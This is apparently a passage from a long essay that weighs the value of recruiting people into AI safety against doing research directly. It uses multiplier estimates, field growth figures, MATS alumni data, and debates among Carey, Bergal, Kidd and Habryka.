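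AI safety probably falls under this exception, since the field is still growing and many forecasters expect transformative AI within a decade or two. That is a good reason to recruit someone this year instead of next year. But such a short deadline leaves time for only one or two generations of recruits, so there is little reason to expect large gains from compounding.

A strong preference for early work favors doing research over recruiting, unless the recruits go on to recruit others. Tomasik quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who would very likely have taken $10 million immediately over $20 million in five years. That implies a discount of about 15% a year, or roughly 10% after allowing for investment returns. If the same 10% applied to people's work, M in the base case would fall from 0.9 to 0.8, because a recruit's work comes later than the research the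 recruiter gave up.

### Nine years later

In January 2013, Ryan Carey told Pat that the argument seemed correct and linked to Wage's post. By the time he wrote *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* (2021), he thought nobody in effective altruism still believed it. The movement had grown by more than 50% a year around 2010, but by only around 10% a year in 2018–2020. Carey expected that such growth would almost certainly level off once the ideas had reached everyone susceptible to them, so earlier outreach would only bring the movement to its full size sooner. He said he had seen similar patterns in AI safety.

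Zander Redwood had predicted this in a comment on Wage's original post, which Tomasik reproduces. Redwood thought diminishing returns would come quickly, because the people who joined in the next couple of years would be the easiest to attract. They were also likely to be among the most enthusiastic and to have the best prospects, so later recruits might be less valuable as well as fewer.

The same thing happens to individuals. Carey found that his best friends were much easier to recruit than his other friends, who were easier than their friends in turn, and that recruiting became harder after university. The people who did the most good with him or because of him included close friends from high school and from a local discussion group. Recruiting as a student seemed to have achieved potentially much more than his direct work, while his later recruiting seemed to have achieved less. (He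 also complained that recruits rarely change their minds along with the recruiter, and has sometimes advised students not to spend too much time on recruiting.)

Falling personal returns affect both n and R. Suppose a recruiter with the more favorable inputs brings in one person in her first year, half a person in her second and a quarter in her third. Her multiplier falls from 2.9 to 1.4 and then to 0.7, so she should stop after two years, even though her three-year average is well above 1. Her recruits may run out of candidates even sooner, because friends tend to share friends. If she met a recruit through a university club, many of the people he would think of asking are already members.

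Carey's experience is one person's, and it applies less to organisations. BlueDot doesn't depend on its founders' friends, and a student group gets new first-years every autumn. A group or a course can therefore keep recruiting at a steady rate long after its organisers have asked everyone they know. But this recruitment doesn't compound, because it comes from the organisation's continued work rather than from earlier recruits.

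### How fast AI safety is growing

Carey's remark about AI safety has held up less well than the rest of his post. 80,000 Hours reports that the field grew from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. That would be average growth of a little over 50% a year, about as fast as effective altruism grew around 2010.

The later figure comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, in which Stephen McAleese listed the field's organisations and estimated the staff of each. He counted about 600 people in technical work and 500 in other work such as policy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The total grew by 40% a year. But the curves he fitted to his data rise more slowly, by 21% a year for technical staff and, in a revised version, about 30% a year for the others.

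The non-technical count probably accounts for most of the gap. At 30% a year, 100 people would have become about 220 in three years, not 500, so McAleese probably missed many people in 2022, counted too generously in 2025, or both. One reader, who worked at a Cambridge research centre that McAleese had listed with 25 staff, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Another, a technical safety researcher at a university, thought the total was much too low because many people work on AI safety outside self-described AI safety organisations. Growth of 20–30% a year seems the safest estimate for recent years, and it fits the 25% that MATS reported for researchers. That is about half effective altruism's early growth rate, but two to three times the rate it had slowed to by 2020.

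A third reader thought growth in technical staff was already starting to slow. McAleese replied that he had counted in September, so he had missed organisations founded later in 2025. His 2022 model had predicted 484 technical staff by 2025, and he found 620, which also suggests that growth had not yet slowed.

The number of AI safety papers has grown much faster than the number of AI safety researchers. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares research on AI safety with research on AI ethics, found 34 safety papers at the venues it covers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. If the number of safety researchers grows by a quarter each year while the number of papers more than doubles, many of the papers must come from people McAleese didn't count. Some of these people are probably machine-learning researchers who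 turned to safety without being recruited, because it had become an important topic in their field.

Carey was writing just before the growth of technical AI safety sped up. In McAleese's data, the field grew slowly until about 2020 and quickly afterwards. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the growth to advanced language models, which interested far more people in AI, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active recruiting. Both could be true, because a movement that has reached nearly everyone susceptible to its ideas can start growing again if events make more people susceptible, and recruiters working at the time will bring in more people than they could have before.

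The growth figures also give a rough upper limit for R. If existing members were responsible for all of the field's 21% annual growth, each would account for about two newcomers over a ten-year career. With a counterfactual share of 0.3 and the discount for lateness, R would be about 0.4, which would raise M in the base case to 1.5. But full-time staff at places like BlueDot and MATS do much of the recruiting, and language models brought in some of the newcomers. The recruiter in the base case breaks even if ordinary recruits are responsible for about a quarter of the field's growth.

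It is hard to say whether recruits are recruiting others. Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship trains students to build AI safety groups, and according to 80,000 Hours, most participants so far have gone on to pursue research roles. They may have brought in several people while they were students, but most don't make a career of recruiting.

### Pyramid schemes and first-order work

Ord answered the comparison with pyramid schemes in the comments on Wage's post, long before Millwood raised it again. In the passage Tomasik quotes, Ord pointed out that members of a pyramid scheme try to profit from those below them, whereas people who recruit for a cause gain no private benefit from their recruits. He compared recruiting for a cause to hiring at Google, whose founders were right to spend some of their time hiring programmers, and then recruiters, instead of writing all the code themselves.

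This refutes the suggestion that recruiting is a swindle, but it doesn't answer Millwood's worry about overoptimistic recruiters, who can still be honest. Ord accepted that the argument for haste depends on how quickly recruiting gets harder. If only four people are interested, he pointed out, one might be able to convince all of them whether one starts early or late.

He also thought that a movement whose members join only to recruit others wouldn't achieve much lasting growth, even if it promised to start its real work later. He thought it would persuade far more people if it spent a large part of its time, "maybe half?", on first-order work, his term for direct work.

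Owen Cotton-Barratt came to a similar view in *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015), a working paper that models how people become aware of a movement and how favourably they see it. He argued that direct work shows that members are committed and that there is something useful to do. In a promising area with no track record, it may be one of the most effective ways to attract people. He concluded that young movements should pay close attention to how their activities affect growth, while relatively mature ones usually do better to focus on direct work. In a 2017 foreword, he added that some problems may need only a small community of the people best placed to contribute, because a larger one would make it harder for them to coordinate.

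If the recruit in the base case spends half his time recruiting, as Ord's "half" implies, he does half as much research, and the break-even calculation values his own work to the recruiter at 0.45 instead of 0.9. To make up for that, he has to bring in at least half a recruit of equal value over his career. With a counterfactual share of 0.3, that means recruiting nearly two people, or more if they start much later than he does. A student who joins early and has many friends outside the field might manage it, but someone whose friends have all heard the case already would do better to spend the time on research.

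## What recruits go on to do

Someone who spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at its AIRCS workshops later described the participant they had most obviously influenced. This participant seemed quite uninterested in working on AI safety when the two started talking, but had decided to do it by the end of the conversation. A few months later, the participant quit a job outside machine learning and joined OpenAI to work on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), and has done so ever since.

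The helper told this story in a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a 2025 post in which Kidd argues that people who start organisations and build the field deserve more status because of their multiplier effects. The helper calls such outcomes "paradoxical impact", after drugs that sometimes have the opposite of their intended effect. The helper still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm, and thinks any failures were more from achieving little than from doing damage.

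Recruiting is especially exposed to this risk for the same reason it looks so attractive, which is that a recruiter spends a few hours with someone who then works for years. She therefore knows little about his goals and has almost no control over what he does. If the recruit in the more favorable version of the running example does as much harm as she expected him to do good, M is −2.9 instead of 2.9, whereas a researcher whose year of work backfires to the same degree does only one year's worth of harm.

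The helper also suspects that the people who are quickest to persuade may be more confused about strategy than others. If so, the next person to talk to them, perhaps a recruiter for an AI company, will also find them easy to persuade.

### Where MATS alumni work

In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader worried that recruiting programmes supply people to capabilities work. Another answered that only 1.4% of MATS alumni work on capabilities. MATS then replied with a less favourable figure, saying its alumni hold eight safety roles for every capabilities role.

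The 1.4% figure comes from MATS's 2024 alumni survey, in which one of the 72 respondents was working on capabilities. Another 35 said they were working or interning on "AI alignment/control", and 21 were doing alignment research independently. The ratio of alignment to capabilities work was therefore 35 to 1 among people with jobs or internships, or 56 to 1 if the independent researchers are included.

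MATS originally published 7%, based on five people. It then removed two who hadn't finished the programme in time to be covered by the survey, and two more who had answered after it compiled its statistics. Including the two late answers would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, which MATS considers misleading because several other alumni also answered late. The numbers are so small that including those two people changes the ratio among employed alumni from 35 to 1 to about 12 to 1.

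More than half of the alumni, roughly 85 people, didn't respond. Someone who has left for a capabilities job may well be less inclined to answer a survey from an AI safety programme. If one in ten of the non-respondents worked on capabilities, the true share among all alumni would have been about 6%.

Respondents to this survey categorized their own jobs without an outside definition of "safety role", so the term covered any job its holder considered one. When asked, MATS explained that alumni on the safety teams of large AI companies generally chose alignment, and that some of them also chose capabilities.

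The eight-to-one ratio comes from what MATS calls its longitudinal career data. The reply doesn't define either kind of role or give the number of alumni covered. If the data cover the pre-2025 alumni, 80% of whom work in AI safety or security, then about 10% work on capabilities. In the comments on his post, Kidd estimated that about 2% of alumni work on capabilities at frontier labs, the companies that build the most powerful systems. That would make the ratio 40 to 1. The two estimates are compatible if most of the 10% work elsewhere, such as at companies that build ordinary machine learning products, which presumably do less to increase the risk.

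Other MATS figures show how much the share of recruits working on AI safety depends on the definition. Among the 36 scholars in the extension to one 2024 programme, MATS found that 61% were working full time on AI safety about five months later and another 22% were doing "some safety related work". An analyst could reasonably include or exclude that 22%. MATS's analysis of the 2025 alumni survey also has a column headed "frontier lab", which includes between 50% and 100% of each cohort. MATS doesn't define the column, but it can hardly mean that so many alumni work at frontier labs.

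MATS seems to agree that it needs better data. Its job advertisement *Impact Analyst* (2026) describes the organisation's view of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be". The new analyst is to build a reliable source of data on what fellows do afterwards.

### What eight to one implies

Let h be the harm an average capabilities recruit does divided by the good an average safety recruit does. If eight of nine recruits work on safety and one works on capabilities, together they do as much good as 8 − h safety recruits. The total is positive if h is less than 8.

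That is the condition for recruiting to be better than doing nothing, but less harm is enough to make it worse than doing the research oneself. The table shows M, assuming that capabilities recruits have the same counterfactual share, career length and delay as safety recruits.

| h | Base case, 8 to 1 | Kinder inputs, 8 to 1 | Kinder inputs, 40 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
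| 5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 20 | −1.2 | −3.8 | 1.4 |

Even with the more favorable inputs, a recruiter who produces eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher should go back to research if h is above about 4.9. If the ratio is 40 to 1, she can keep recruiting as long as h is below about 26. Which ratio is right therefore matters a great deal, but only to someone who thinks that capabilities researchers do much more harm than safety researchers do good.

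The assumption of equal counterfactual shares could easily be wrong. In 2023, MATS argued that most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway, since the median scholar was already a master's or PhD student in a technical subject and only 10% were undergraduates. That would make c low for those who went into capabilities work. If c is 0.3 for safety recruits and 0.1 for capabilities recruits, the total stays positive until h reaches 24. But the AIRCS participant had a job outside machine learning and went to OpenAI within months of the conversations, so c was probably close to 1 in that case. If c were 1 for all capabilities recruits and still 0.3 for safety recruits, an h of 2.4 would cancel the benefit.

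Alumni counts also don't show who a programme diverted from capabilities into safety. If just one of the eight safety recruits would otherwise have taken a capabilities job like the ninth recruit's, diverting that person prevents as much harm as the ninth causes, however large h is. This is a real possibility for MATS if it is right about where its scholars were heading. The alumni ratio therefore can't be used to tell whether a programme does more good than harm without some idea of what its alumni would have done otherwise, which no programme has published.

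### How harmful a capabilities recruit is

MATS itself thinks h is tiny. In the 2023 post, it estimated that one more median MATS scholar in safety is worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers, which puts h between 0.1 and 0.2. It argued that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety research has more easy discoveries left. In its more recent reply, MATS suggested that one new safety researcher offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, though it added that 10 "isn't crazy".

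The harm is negligible on any of these numbers. If h is 0.2 and one recruit in nine goes into capabilities, almost all of the loss is the safety work that recruit doesn't do. However, the remark about image generation concerns the median researcher across AI. A recruit who is good enough to get into MATS and then joins a frontier lab is probably well above that median, and probably works on something more consequential.

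The reader who cited the 1.4% argued from neglectedness, using made-up numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers improves from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half of the recruits went into capabilities.

A simple calculation supports this argument. Suppose progress in capabilities is proportional to the number of researchers, and recruiting adds 5% to the number of capabilities researchers and 50% to the number of safety researchers. A dangerous system that was ten years away would then arrive about half a year sooner. Safety researchers would have less time, but with 50% more people they would still get about 43% more work done before the system arrived. This assumes that the extra capabilities researchers do no harm beyond shortening the time available, and that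 the new safety researchers do useful work.

Another reader disputed the assumption about useful work. Some safety research makes current systems reliable enough to sell but doesn't show how to control much more capable ones. If companies respond by deploying systems that are always slightly more powerful than they can safely handle, such research speeds up capabilities and may mostly backfire. This reader once believed an extreme version of the claim but no longer does. On that view, part of the eight should be counted with the one.

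In a related criticism, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, commented on Kidd's post that safety researchers at frontier labs have held back public understanding of how hard the problem is. He argued that working there has pressured many people to drastically understate the difficulty and the risks. Kidd thinks the labs' safety work does have value and would like more people to do it.

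Their disagreement affects the ratio far more than any correction to a survey could. Kidd estimates that 22% of alumni work on AI safety at for-profit companies, which include small safety start-ups as well as frontier labs. His figures of 80% in safety and 2% in capabilities at frontier labs give a ratio of 40 to 1. If the 22% do nothing useful, the ratio is 58 to 2, or 29 to 1. If they do as much harm as the capabilities researchers, it is 58 to 24, or about 2.4 to 1. When told of the for-profit share, the former AIRCS helper said that in Kidd's position they would find it much more alarming than what had happened with AIRCS.

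Kidd accepts that some people will see this work as "safetywashing", or making a company look safer than it is. He also concedes that companies alumni join today may later lose the field's trust, as OpenAI did after the years of the AIRCS workshops. A recruiter can't do much about this beyond encouraging people to think carefully about where they work, which is roughly what Kidd recommends.

Recruits can also disappoint without doing any harm. One critic in the same discussion thinks multipliers are overrated because people so often leave the real problem for an easier one that doesn't matter. He believes this has happened at MATS and that new founders are especially prone to it. He later said he had made the point too aggressively, that MATS supports good research overall, and that most of the field shares the priorities he objects to. If he is right about the priorities, the main effect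 is a lower q, which a recruiter would never notice from a list of her recruits' employers.

### The founding of the labs

The argument so far assumes that recruits who work on capabilities do so as employees. Some start companies instead, and a founder can have far more influence. One reader of Bergal's post suggested that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted from efforts to build a field concerned with existential risk. The reader concluded that if these companies count, field-building "has probably been strongly net negative to date", but was unsure whether they should count.

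Bergal replied that anyone who blames field-building for speeding up the labs should also credit it with the whole movement concerned about catastrophic risk. She thinks the world would be worse without that movement. Powerful AI might have arrived somewhat later, but she doesn't think the delay would have allowed much more useful preparation, and she thinks people would have been less aware of the risks.

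Habryka thinks it is "pretty plausible" that field-building has been strongly net negative if the labs are counted among its effects, but he doesn't find it obvious. He too insists on counting the benefits as broadly as the harms. The benefits he includes are a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and a community that people around the world turn to when deciding what to do about AI. He suspects these may outweigh the harm the labs have done by accelerating AI.

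Kidd and Habryka are both right that the accounting has to be symmetrical, but that doesn't tell us which total is larger. Each total includes something enormous that nobody can measure, and each could be off by more than the difference between them. Kidd and Habryka also list different people. When Kidd praised founders in AI safety, Habryka asked whether the central examples weren't the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Kidd answered with Redwood, METR, MATS and others. He also said he knew of only two companies from AI safety that sell training data and environments for AI systems, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety.

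Counting organisations is not much help if a few of them matter more than all the rest. Suppose that one capabilities recruit in a thousand founds a major lab, and that this does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary safety recruit does good. This adds 10 to the average h, which is enough to make the total negative when there are eight safety recruits for each capabilities recruit. A programme would need about 9,000 recruits to expect one such founder, so an alumni survey would almost certainly show nothing wrong. Benefits could be just as concentrated, since a single recruit who found a way to make advanced AI safe could outweigh everyone else.

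The history of the labs matters less to someone deciding whether to recruit now. As Bergal points out, people who are not especially concerned about catastrophe now bring so much money and interest to AI that one more recruiting programme can hardly speed it up. A few determined people could greatly change the field's pace when DeepMind began, but a recruit who joins a lab today is one of thousands of employees, many of whom the lab could replace. Bergal expects most programmes to add far more to the work on catastrophic risks than to AI progress.

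### Different kinds of field-building

Habryka mainly objects that some field-building undermines what other field-building has achieved. He thinks some of it is predictably extremely good for the world and some predictably extremely bad. He said no one-sentence test could adequately separate the two, but offered a rough one. Bad field-building mostly sends people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or becoming more powerful themselves, while good field-building puts people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately.

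Bergal also recommends judging specific efforts and the people they affect, and says one can be sceptical of some efforts and enthusiastic about others. She acknowledges that field-building can misrepresent important ideas to a wide audience, alienate potential sympathisers, or empower people who make things worse. Her example of substantial harm is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist donor whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023. Her best guess is that the work of groups focused on catastrophic risks has been very positive overall, even counting him.

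If Habryka and Bergal are right that programmes differ this much, their average is a poor guide to any one recruiter's h. She can influence h by choosing whom she recruits and which jobs she encourages them to take. MATS said in 2023 that it tried to do this by advertising mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety channels, requiring applicants to know the basic arguments about AI risk, and paying much less than an industry internship so that people who only wanted a career in AI would go elsewhere.

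People disagree about whether this selection still works. Habryka claims that at the end of a recent MATS programme, half of the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. He blames growing demand for skilled engineers from companies that pay extremely well and don't need employees who think about strategy. Kidd says the claim about half the participants is incorrect. He agrees that more mentors now care mainly about how well a fellow can carry out research, but he sees this as an advantage and reports that measures of technical ability have risen steadily.

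Someone who took part in both the fourth and eighth MATS programmes gave an account somewhere between theirs, saying that a few people in the eighth seemed never to have thought about existential risk but most were very concerned about it. This participant suggested that MATS state on its website that AI could kill everyone, which might put off applicants who mostly want something for their CV. MATS could easily try this. The statement might also put off some excellent engineers, and whether that is a loss depends on what they would have gone on to do.

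### When the recruiter changes her mind

Recruits can also keep doing what they were asked to do after the recruiter has stopped believing in it. In *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, Carey gave this as one of his reasons against recruiting. Effective altruism was supposed to commit its members to a question, how to do the most good, and its leaders often reminded them of this, but Carey found that members' habits and attitudes still hardened severely. When leaders moved on to what they now considered higher priorities, people complained that the new message didn't represent the movement.

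A commenter called AGB replied that this is an argument for recruiting. In AGB's example, you can spend 2015 working on cause P or recruiting for the movement, and a year of recruiting produces two years of work by people as good as you. By 2020 you have concluded that cause Q is ten times better than P, and only a quarter of your recruits have moved to Q with you. They contribute six months of work on Q, which is worth five years on P. Recruiting was therefore worth five times as much as a year of direct work on P, although you had expected it to be worth only twice as much.

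AGB left out the recruits who stayed with P. Their year and a half still has value, and it brings the total to 6.5 years of work on P. AGB suggested that doing the research oneself would win if 99% of recruits failed to move, but recruiting still wins by a little over two to one once the work on P is counted. Recruits who never change their minds do no worse than you expected when you recruited them.

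The example is generous in that it treats all of the recruited work as happening after the discovery of Q. Suppose instead that, in the base case, the field discovers something ten times better halfway through the recruit's ten years, and he has a 25% chance of switching to it. M then rises from 0.9 to about 1.7, which is a smaller gain than AGB's but enough to take the recruiter past break-even.

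The result changes if P turns out to be harmful, as some people now think of safety work at frontier labs such as OpenAI, where the AIRCS participant still works. If nobody leaves P for other work, two recruited years on it do twice as much harm as the one year the recruiter would have spent on it herself. She then has much more reason to care whether her recruits can change their minds.

Carey accepted much of AGB's argument, which he said had changed his view of the issue a lot. He added a note to his post saying that recruits' fixed views don't count against the haste consideration as such, and only make recruiting less good than one might hope. But he didn't accept that uncertainty favours recruiting, which he called "a pretty bad way to deal with uncertainty". In his experience recruits update their views only a little, so little is gained from their changing course, and people who joined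 because of one cause seldom switch to another just because they share a group. AGB's example also omits a drawback of recruiting. Someone who spends a year persuading others becomes more fixed in her own ideas and has less time to think about whether they are right.

AGB compares recruiting with a year of work on P, and the arithmetic holds for that comparison. Carey compares it with a year spent trying to find Q. If that year would have led the whole field to Q even slightly sooner, it could easily be worth more than a few recruits, a quarter of whom eventually follow. But most people can't expect to do that, so AGB's comparison is more relevant to them.

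Some recruits do move into AI safety from other causes. Kidd told Bergal that his concern about catastrophic risk began with climate activism, then moved to research on nuclear winter and finally to AI. Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI for 80,000 Hours, first came across effective altruism by searching for the most effective charities. Bergal notes that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now, so groups that recruited for the broader movement ended up supplying people to AI safety. However, she chose her examples from people who now work on AI, whereas Carey's complaint was about recruits who stayed where they were.

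## What the recruiter gives up

In the running example, the recruiter gives up exactly one year of research for each year she spends recruiting. She actually gives up less if somebody else would do the research nearly as well. She gives up more if the year of research would have made her a better researcher, or if her research would have drawn people into the field.

### The marginal hire

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal claims that many marginal hires would do more good building recruiting organisations than they do at places such as Apollo, Redwood, METR, RAND, GovAI, Epoch, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams. She thinks many of them could found a top recruiting organisation or help set the strategy of one in its early days. She relies on intuition here and accepts that a variety of views are plausible. Her colleague Hazell shares her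 intuition and would move "a decent number" of people from research and policy into recruiting if he could.

The claim is about marginal hires. When an organisation loses the last person it hired, it can usually give the job to the next candidate, so it loses only the difference in their output. Suppose the researcher in the base case has a replacement who is 70% as productive and would otherwise have done nothing for the field. If the researcher spends a year recruiting, the field loses only 0.3 of a year of research. Her recruiting still produces 0.9 of a year, so it is three times as good as staying.

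But the same argument applies to the recruit. If employers can fill the recruiter's job that easily, they can probably fill the recruit's too. If someone 70% as productive would otherwise have taken his job, the field gains only 30% of his output. Both sides of the comparison shrink in the same proportion, so the multiplier is 0.9 again. Replaceability favours recruiting only when the recruits take jobs that are harder to fill than the one the recruiter left, which is a reason to look for founders and experienced managers.

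Bergal also compares an ordinary research job with an unusually good recruiting job. Most people who try to found a top organisation won't succeed. Suppose a success produces eight years of research for each year of the founder's time, roughly the earlier estimate for BlueDot, and a failure produces nothing. The founder then needs about a one in eight chance of success to match doing the research directly. That may be a reasonable bet for a capable person. But the estimate for BlueDot depends on an assumed counterfactual share, and BlueDot is one of the programmes that worked.

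Shlegeris had the same doubt, since he didn't know how many of these people had the ability. But he thinks MATS is at least competitive with Redwood and that events have thoroughly refuted any rule of thumb under which people shouldn't have worked on it in its early days.

This is notable coming from the head of a research organisation, but he was judging one very successful programme with hindsight. The two organisations' results are also hard to separate, since without organisations like Redwood, MATS would have fewer mentors and its fellows fewer places to work.

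### Research that brings people in

Greenblatt thinks research and recruiting complement each other, and he wants researchers to recruit more while remaining researchers. If he is right, a researcher who leaves to recruit full time also loses some of what made her good at recruiting.

The careers in Bergal's post give him some support. Nanda took a job at Anthropic, where he had what he calls a fantastic mentor in the researcher Chris Olah and found a kind of research that suited him. After that he was almost certain to stay in the field. Hobbhahn's mentor at MATS, Evan Hubinger, encouraged him to start Apollo. A full-time recruiter can introduce newcomers to mentors like these, but somebody still has to be doing the research that the newcomers join.

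The 2023 survey suggests that research also attracts people who have no direct contact with the researchers. Of the 329 respondents, 12 named Nick Bostrom's writing among their four main influences, 12 named Toby Ord's, and 9 named the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where both men worked. But Bostrom and Ord reached many of their readers through books for a general audience, and few researchers will write a book like *Superintelligence*. Nine respondents named Redwood, and seven of those answers were about its bootcamps. So Redwood, though a research organisation, seems to have influenced careers mostly by running programmes, which fits Greenblatt's advice better than the hope that good papers alone will attract recruits.

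Cotton-Barratt, in *How valuable is movement growth?*, also thinks direct work is usually not a very effective way to build a movement. He made an exception for promising areas with no track record, which in 2015 included existential risk. He advised people in those areas to choose work that clearly demonstrated a way to help, even over work with a bigger immediate effect. The exception is probably weaker now that researchers publish over a thousand AI safety papers a year at major venues, because one more paper does little to show that there is something to work on.

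Policy work may be different. 80,000 Hours cites SB-1047, a California AI bill that set off a wide public debate and was probably many policymakers' first contact with the main issues in AI governance. It adds that people exceptionally well placed to do direct work may also find their best recruiting opportunities through that work, though the opportunities only help if people use them. For example, an academic who doesn't care about mentoring won't develop much talent.

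Suppose that each year of the researcher's ordinary work brings in a fifth as many people as a year of full-time recruiting would. In the base case those people are worth 0.18 of a year, so by leaving she gives up 1.18 years instead of 1, and the multiplier falls from 0.9 to 0.76. With the more favorable inputs it falls from 2.9 to 1.8. This drop is larger because every recruit is worth more, including the ones her research would have attracted.

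### Skill and reputation

According to 80,000 Hours, people generally find it easier to move from direct work into field-building than to move back. Field-builders work across many parts of AI safety, but often shallowly. They have less finished work to show an employer, and they may get less guidance from experienced colleagues. Job descriptions such as "helping to organise an AI policy fellowship" also mean little to people outside the field.

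For a young researcher, the delay in building skill can matter more than the lost year of research. Suppose each year of research makes her 10% more productive, and she has eleven years left, including this one. If she recruits this year and then returns to research, her productivity will be a year behind for the rest of her career. Discounted at 8% a year, the total loss is about two years of research at her present level. This lowers the base-case multiplier from 0.9 to 0.45, while the more favorable inputs give 1.4. If she improves by only 5% a year, she gives up about 1.4 years, and an experienced researcher who has stopped improving gives up only one.

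Short timelines reduce this loss, because the recruiter has fewer years left in which to be behind. If research stops mattering after five years, the researcher who improves by 10% a year loses about 1.4 years. This still reverses the earlier result for a recruit who would otherwise have arrived after the deadline, because the multiplier of 1.15 is now less than what the researcher gives up.

80,000 Hours says that field-building teaches social and entrepreneurial skills, which are hard to automate, and that its quick feedback lets successful projects grow fast. Many senior people at AI safety organisations started out in field-building. The figures above therefore overstate the loss for someone who intends to stay in recruiting, because she will get better at that job too. They apply best to someone who tries recruiting for a year and goes back to research.

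One reader of Bergal's post thought that people worry too much about going back, and that the fear is very much mistaken for anyone above a certain level of ability, especially people already working in AI safety. The reader suggested that Coefficient Giving insure the people it would like to see try. Anyone who failed and couldn't find another decent job would get 2,000 to 5,000 a month for up to five years. The reader expected most claimants to need the money for only a few months, in which case the insurance would cost little. If most needed it for longer, Coefficient Giving would learn that 80,000 Hours' warning is more serious than it looks.

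### Why few researchers switch

80,000 Hours spoke to leaders of organisations throughout the field, who broadly agreed that field-building is among the most impactful work in AI safety and that many people in direct roles should do it instead. They also agreed that good field-builders are very hard to hire, because many qualified people don't apply. 80,000 Hours concludes that the work is badly neglected.

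In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues that incentives make research the sensible choice for most individuals, because research roles often bring higher status, higher pay and better access to offices and advisers. 80,000 Hours also reports that the median technical job pays more than the median field-building job, though many field-building organisations pay competitively.

Lower pay and status affect the recruiter, not AI safety, so they don't belong in the multiplier. They do strengthen the argument that recruiting is neglected. If good people avoid recruiting because it is less prestigious, valuable work goes undone, and someone who doesn't mind the loss of prestige can do a lot of good. But people may also stay in research because they are better at it, or because they doubt that recruiting works as well as recruiters think, so a shortage of applicants doesn't by itself show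 that prestige is the reason.

Kidd acknowledges that he has a conflict of interest because he heads a recruiting organisation, and that his post has less evidence than he would like. 80,000 Hours says it has seen many people leave promising research or policy careers and do even more good as field-builders. Those cases would be very relevant evidence, but in the footnote to that sentence, 80,000 Hours only quotes Bergal's claim about marginal hires and agrees with it.

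It is also unclear how many of these jobs need a researcher. In the comments on Kidd's post, Habryka argued that the best organisations seem to have founders who wrote a lot and developed a good model of the problem while running them, though he called even this a poor predictor. He thinks the biggest problem at MATS is that almost nobody on its staff is a great researcher or tries to do the kind of work it cultivates, which makes the programme harder to steer. Kidd replied that founders should test their ideas thoroughly, but that this needn't mean publishing original research.

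A grantmaker who funds this kind of work took a position closer to Kidd's in a comment on *There is no separate community building track*. They favoured spending time at the start on understanding the field. After that, they said, keeping up with new directions in safety research almost never affected a decision, because most decisions were too crude for such details to matter. News about timelines was an exception.

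The two views probably describe different jobs. Choosing which research mentors a fellowship takes on requires judging research, while deciding whether to fund a student retreat mostly doesn't. If senior professionals from outside can learn enough about AI safety in weeks, as some employers believe, many jobs like the second could go to people who have no safety research to give up. The jobs that do need a good researcher also take the most away from research, since whoever fills them could have been doing good research.

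### Personal fit

80,000 Hours says that different types of people succeed at field-building, but that it helps to be versatile, technically fluent, good with people and good at mentoring. It considers sincere dedication to AI safety the most common trait among successful field-builders. Jake McKinnon, who led Stanford's effective altruism group before he joined 80,000 Hours, recommends the work to versatile people: "If you think you'd be good at almost anything, do fieldbuilding."

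The trouble with McKinnon's rule is that someone who is good at almost anything is probably good at research as well. The choice between research and recruiting depends on how much better she is at one than the other, compared with the people who might do the jobs instead. Suppose Ana would produce ten units of value a year in research or twelve in recruiting, and Ben would produce two in research or six in recruiting. Ana is the better recruiter, and she is better at recruiting than at research. But if the field needs one of each, Ana should do the research and Ben the recruiting, because together they would produce 16 units a year, compared with 14 if they swapped jobs.

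Cotton-Barratt makes the same point about whole movements. People who are best at direct work or at movement-building should generally do what they are best at. How much more movement-building is needed mainly affects the choice of people who could reasonably do either. If Bergal's claim is right, it moves the line between those who should do direct work and those who should build the movement, but it doesn't mean that people far from that line should switch.

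Few people know in advance whether recruiting would be worth the research they give up, but they can often find out without leaving their jobs. 80,000 Hours suggests leading discussions for an online course, mentoring, or organising a talk or dinner party. Trying this on a few evenings takes very little time from a researcher's work, and she will at least learn whether people come back.

### A month or a year

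Carey gives the most specific advice on how long to recruit. In *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, he writes that his very rough sense is that the best amount may be one month of full-time recruiting for some people and a year for others. He particularly warns top students, who might become distinguished academics or policymakers, that their time may be better spent preparing for those careers.

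His advice follows from his observation that close friends are the easiest to recruit. Suppose a researcher's first month of recruiting leads to as much direct work, after all the discounts, as five months of her own research, and each later month of recruiting yields half as much as the one before. She spends the rest of the year on research.

| Months of recruiting | Yield of the last of those months | Total for the year |
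|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12 |
| 1 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 17.75 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 17.4 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 15.8 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 13.0 |
| 12 | less than 0.01 | 10.0 |

She does best by recruiting for three months and doing research for nine, which yields 17.75 months of work. A year of research alone yields 12, and a year of recruiting alone yields about 10. A fourth month of recruiting would yield only 0.63 of a month's work, less than the full month of research she could do instead.

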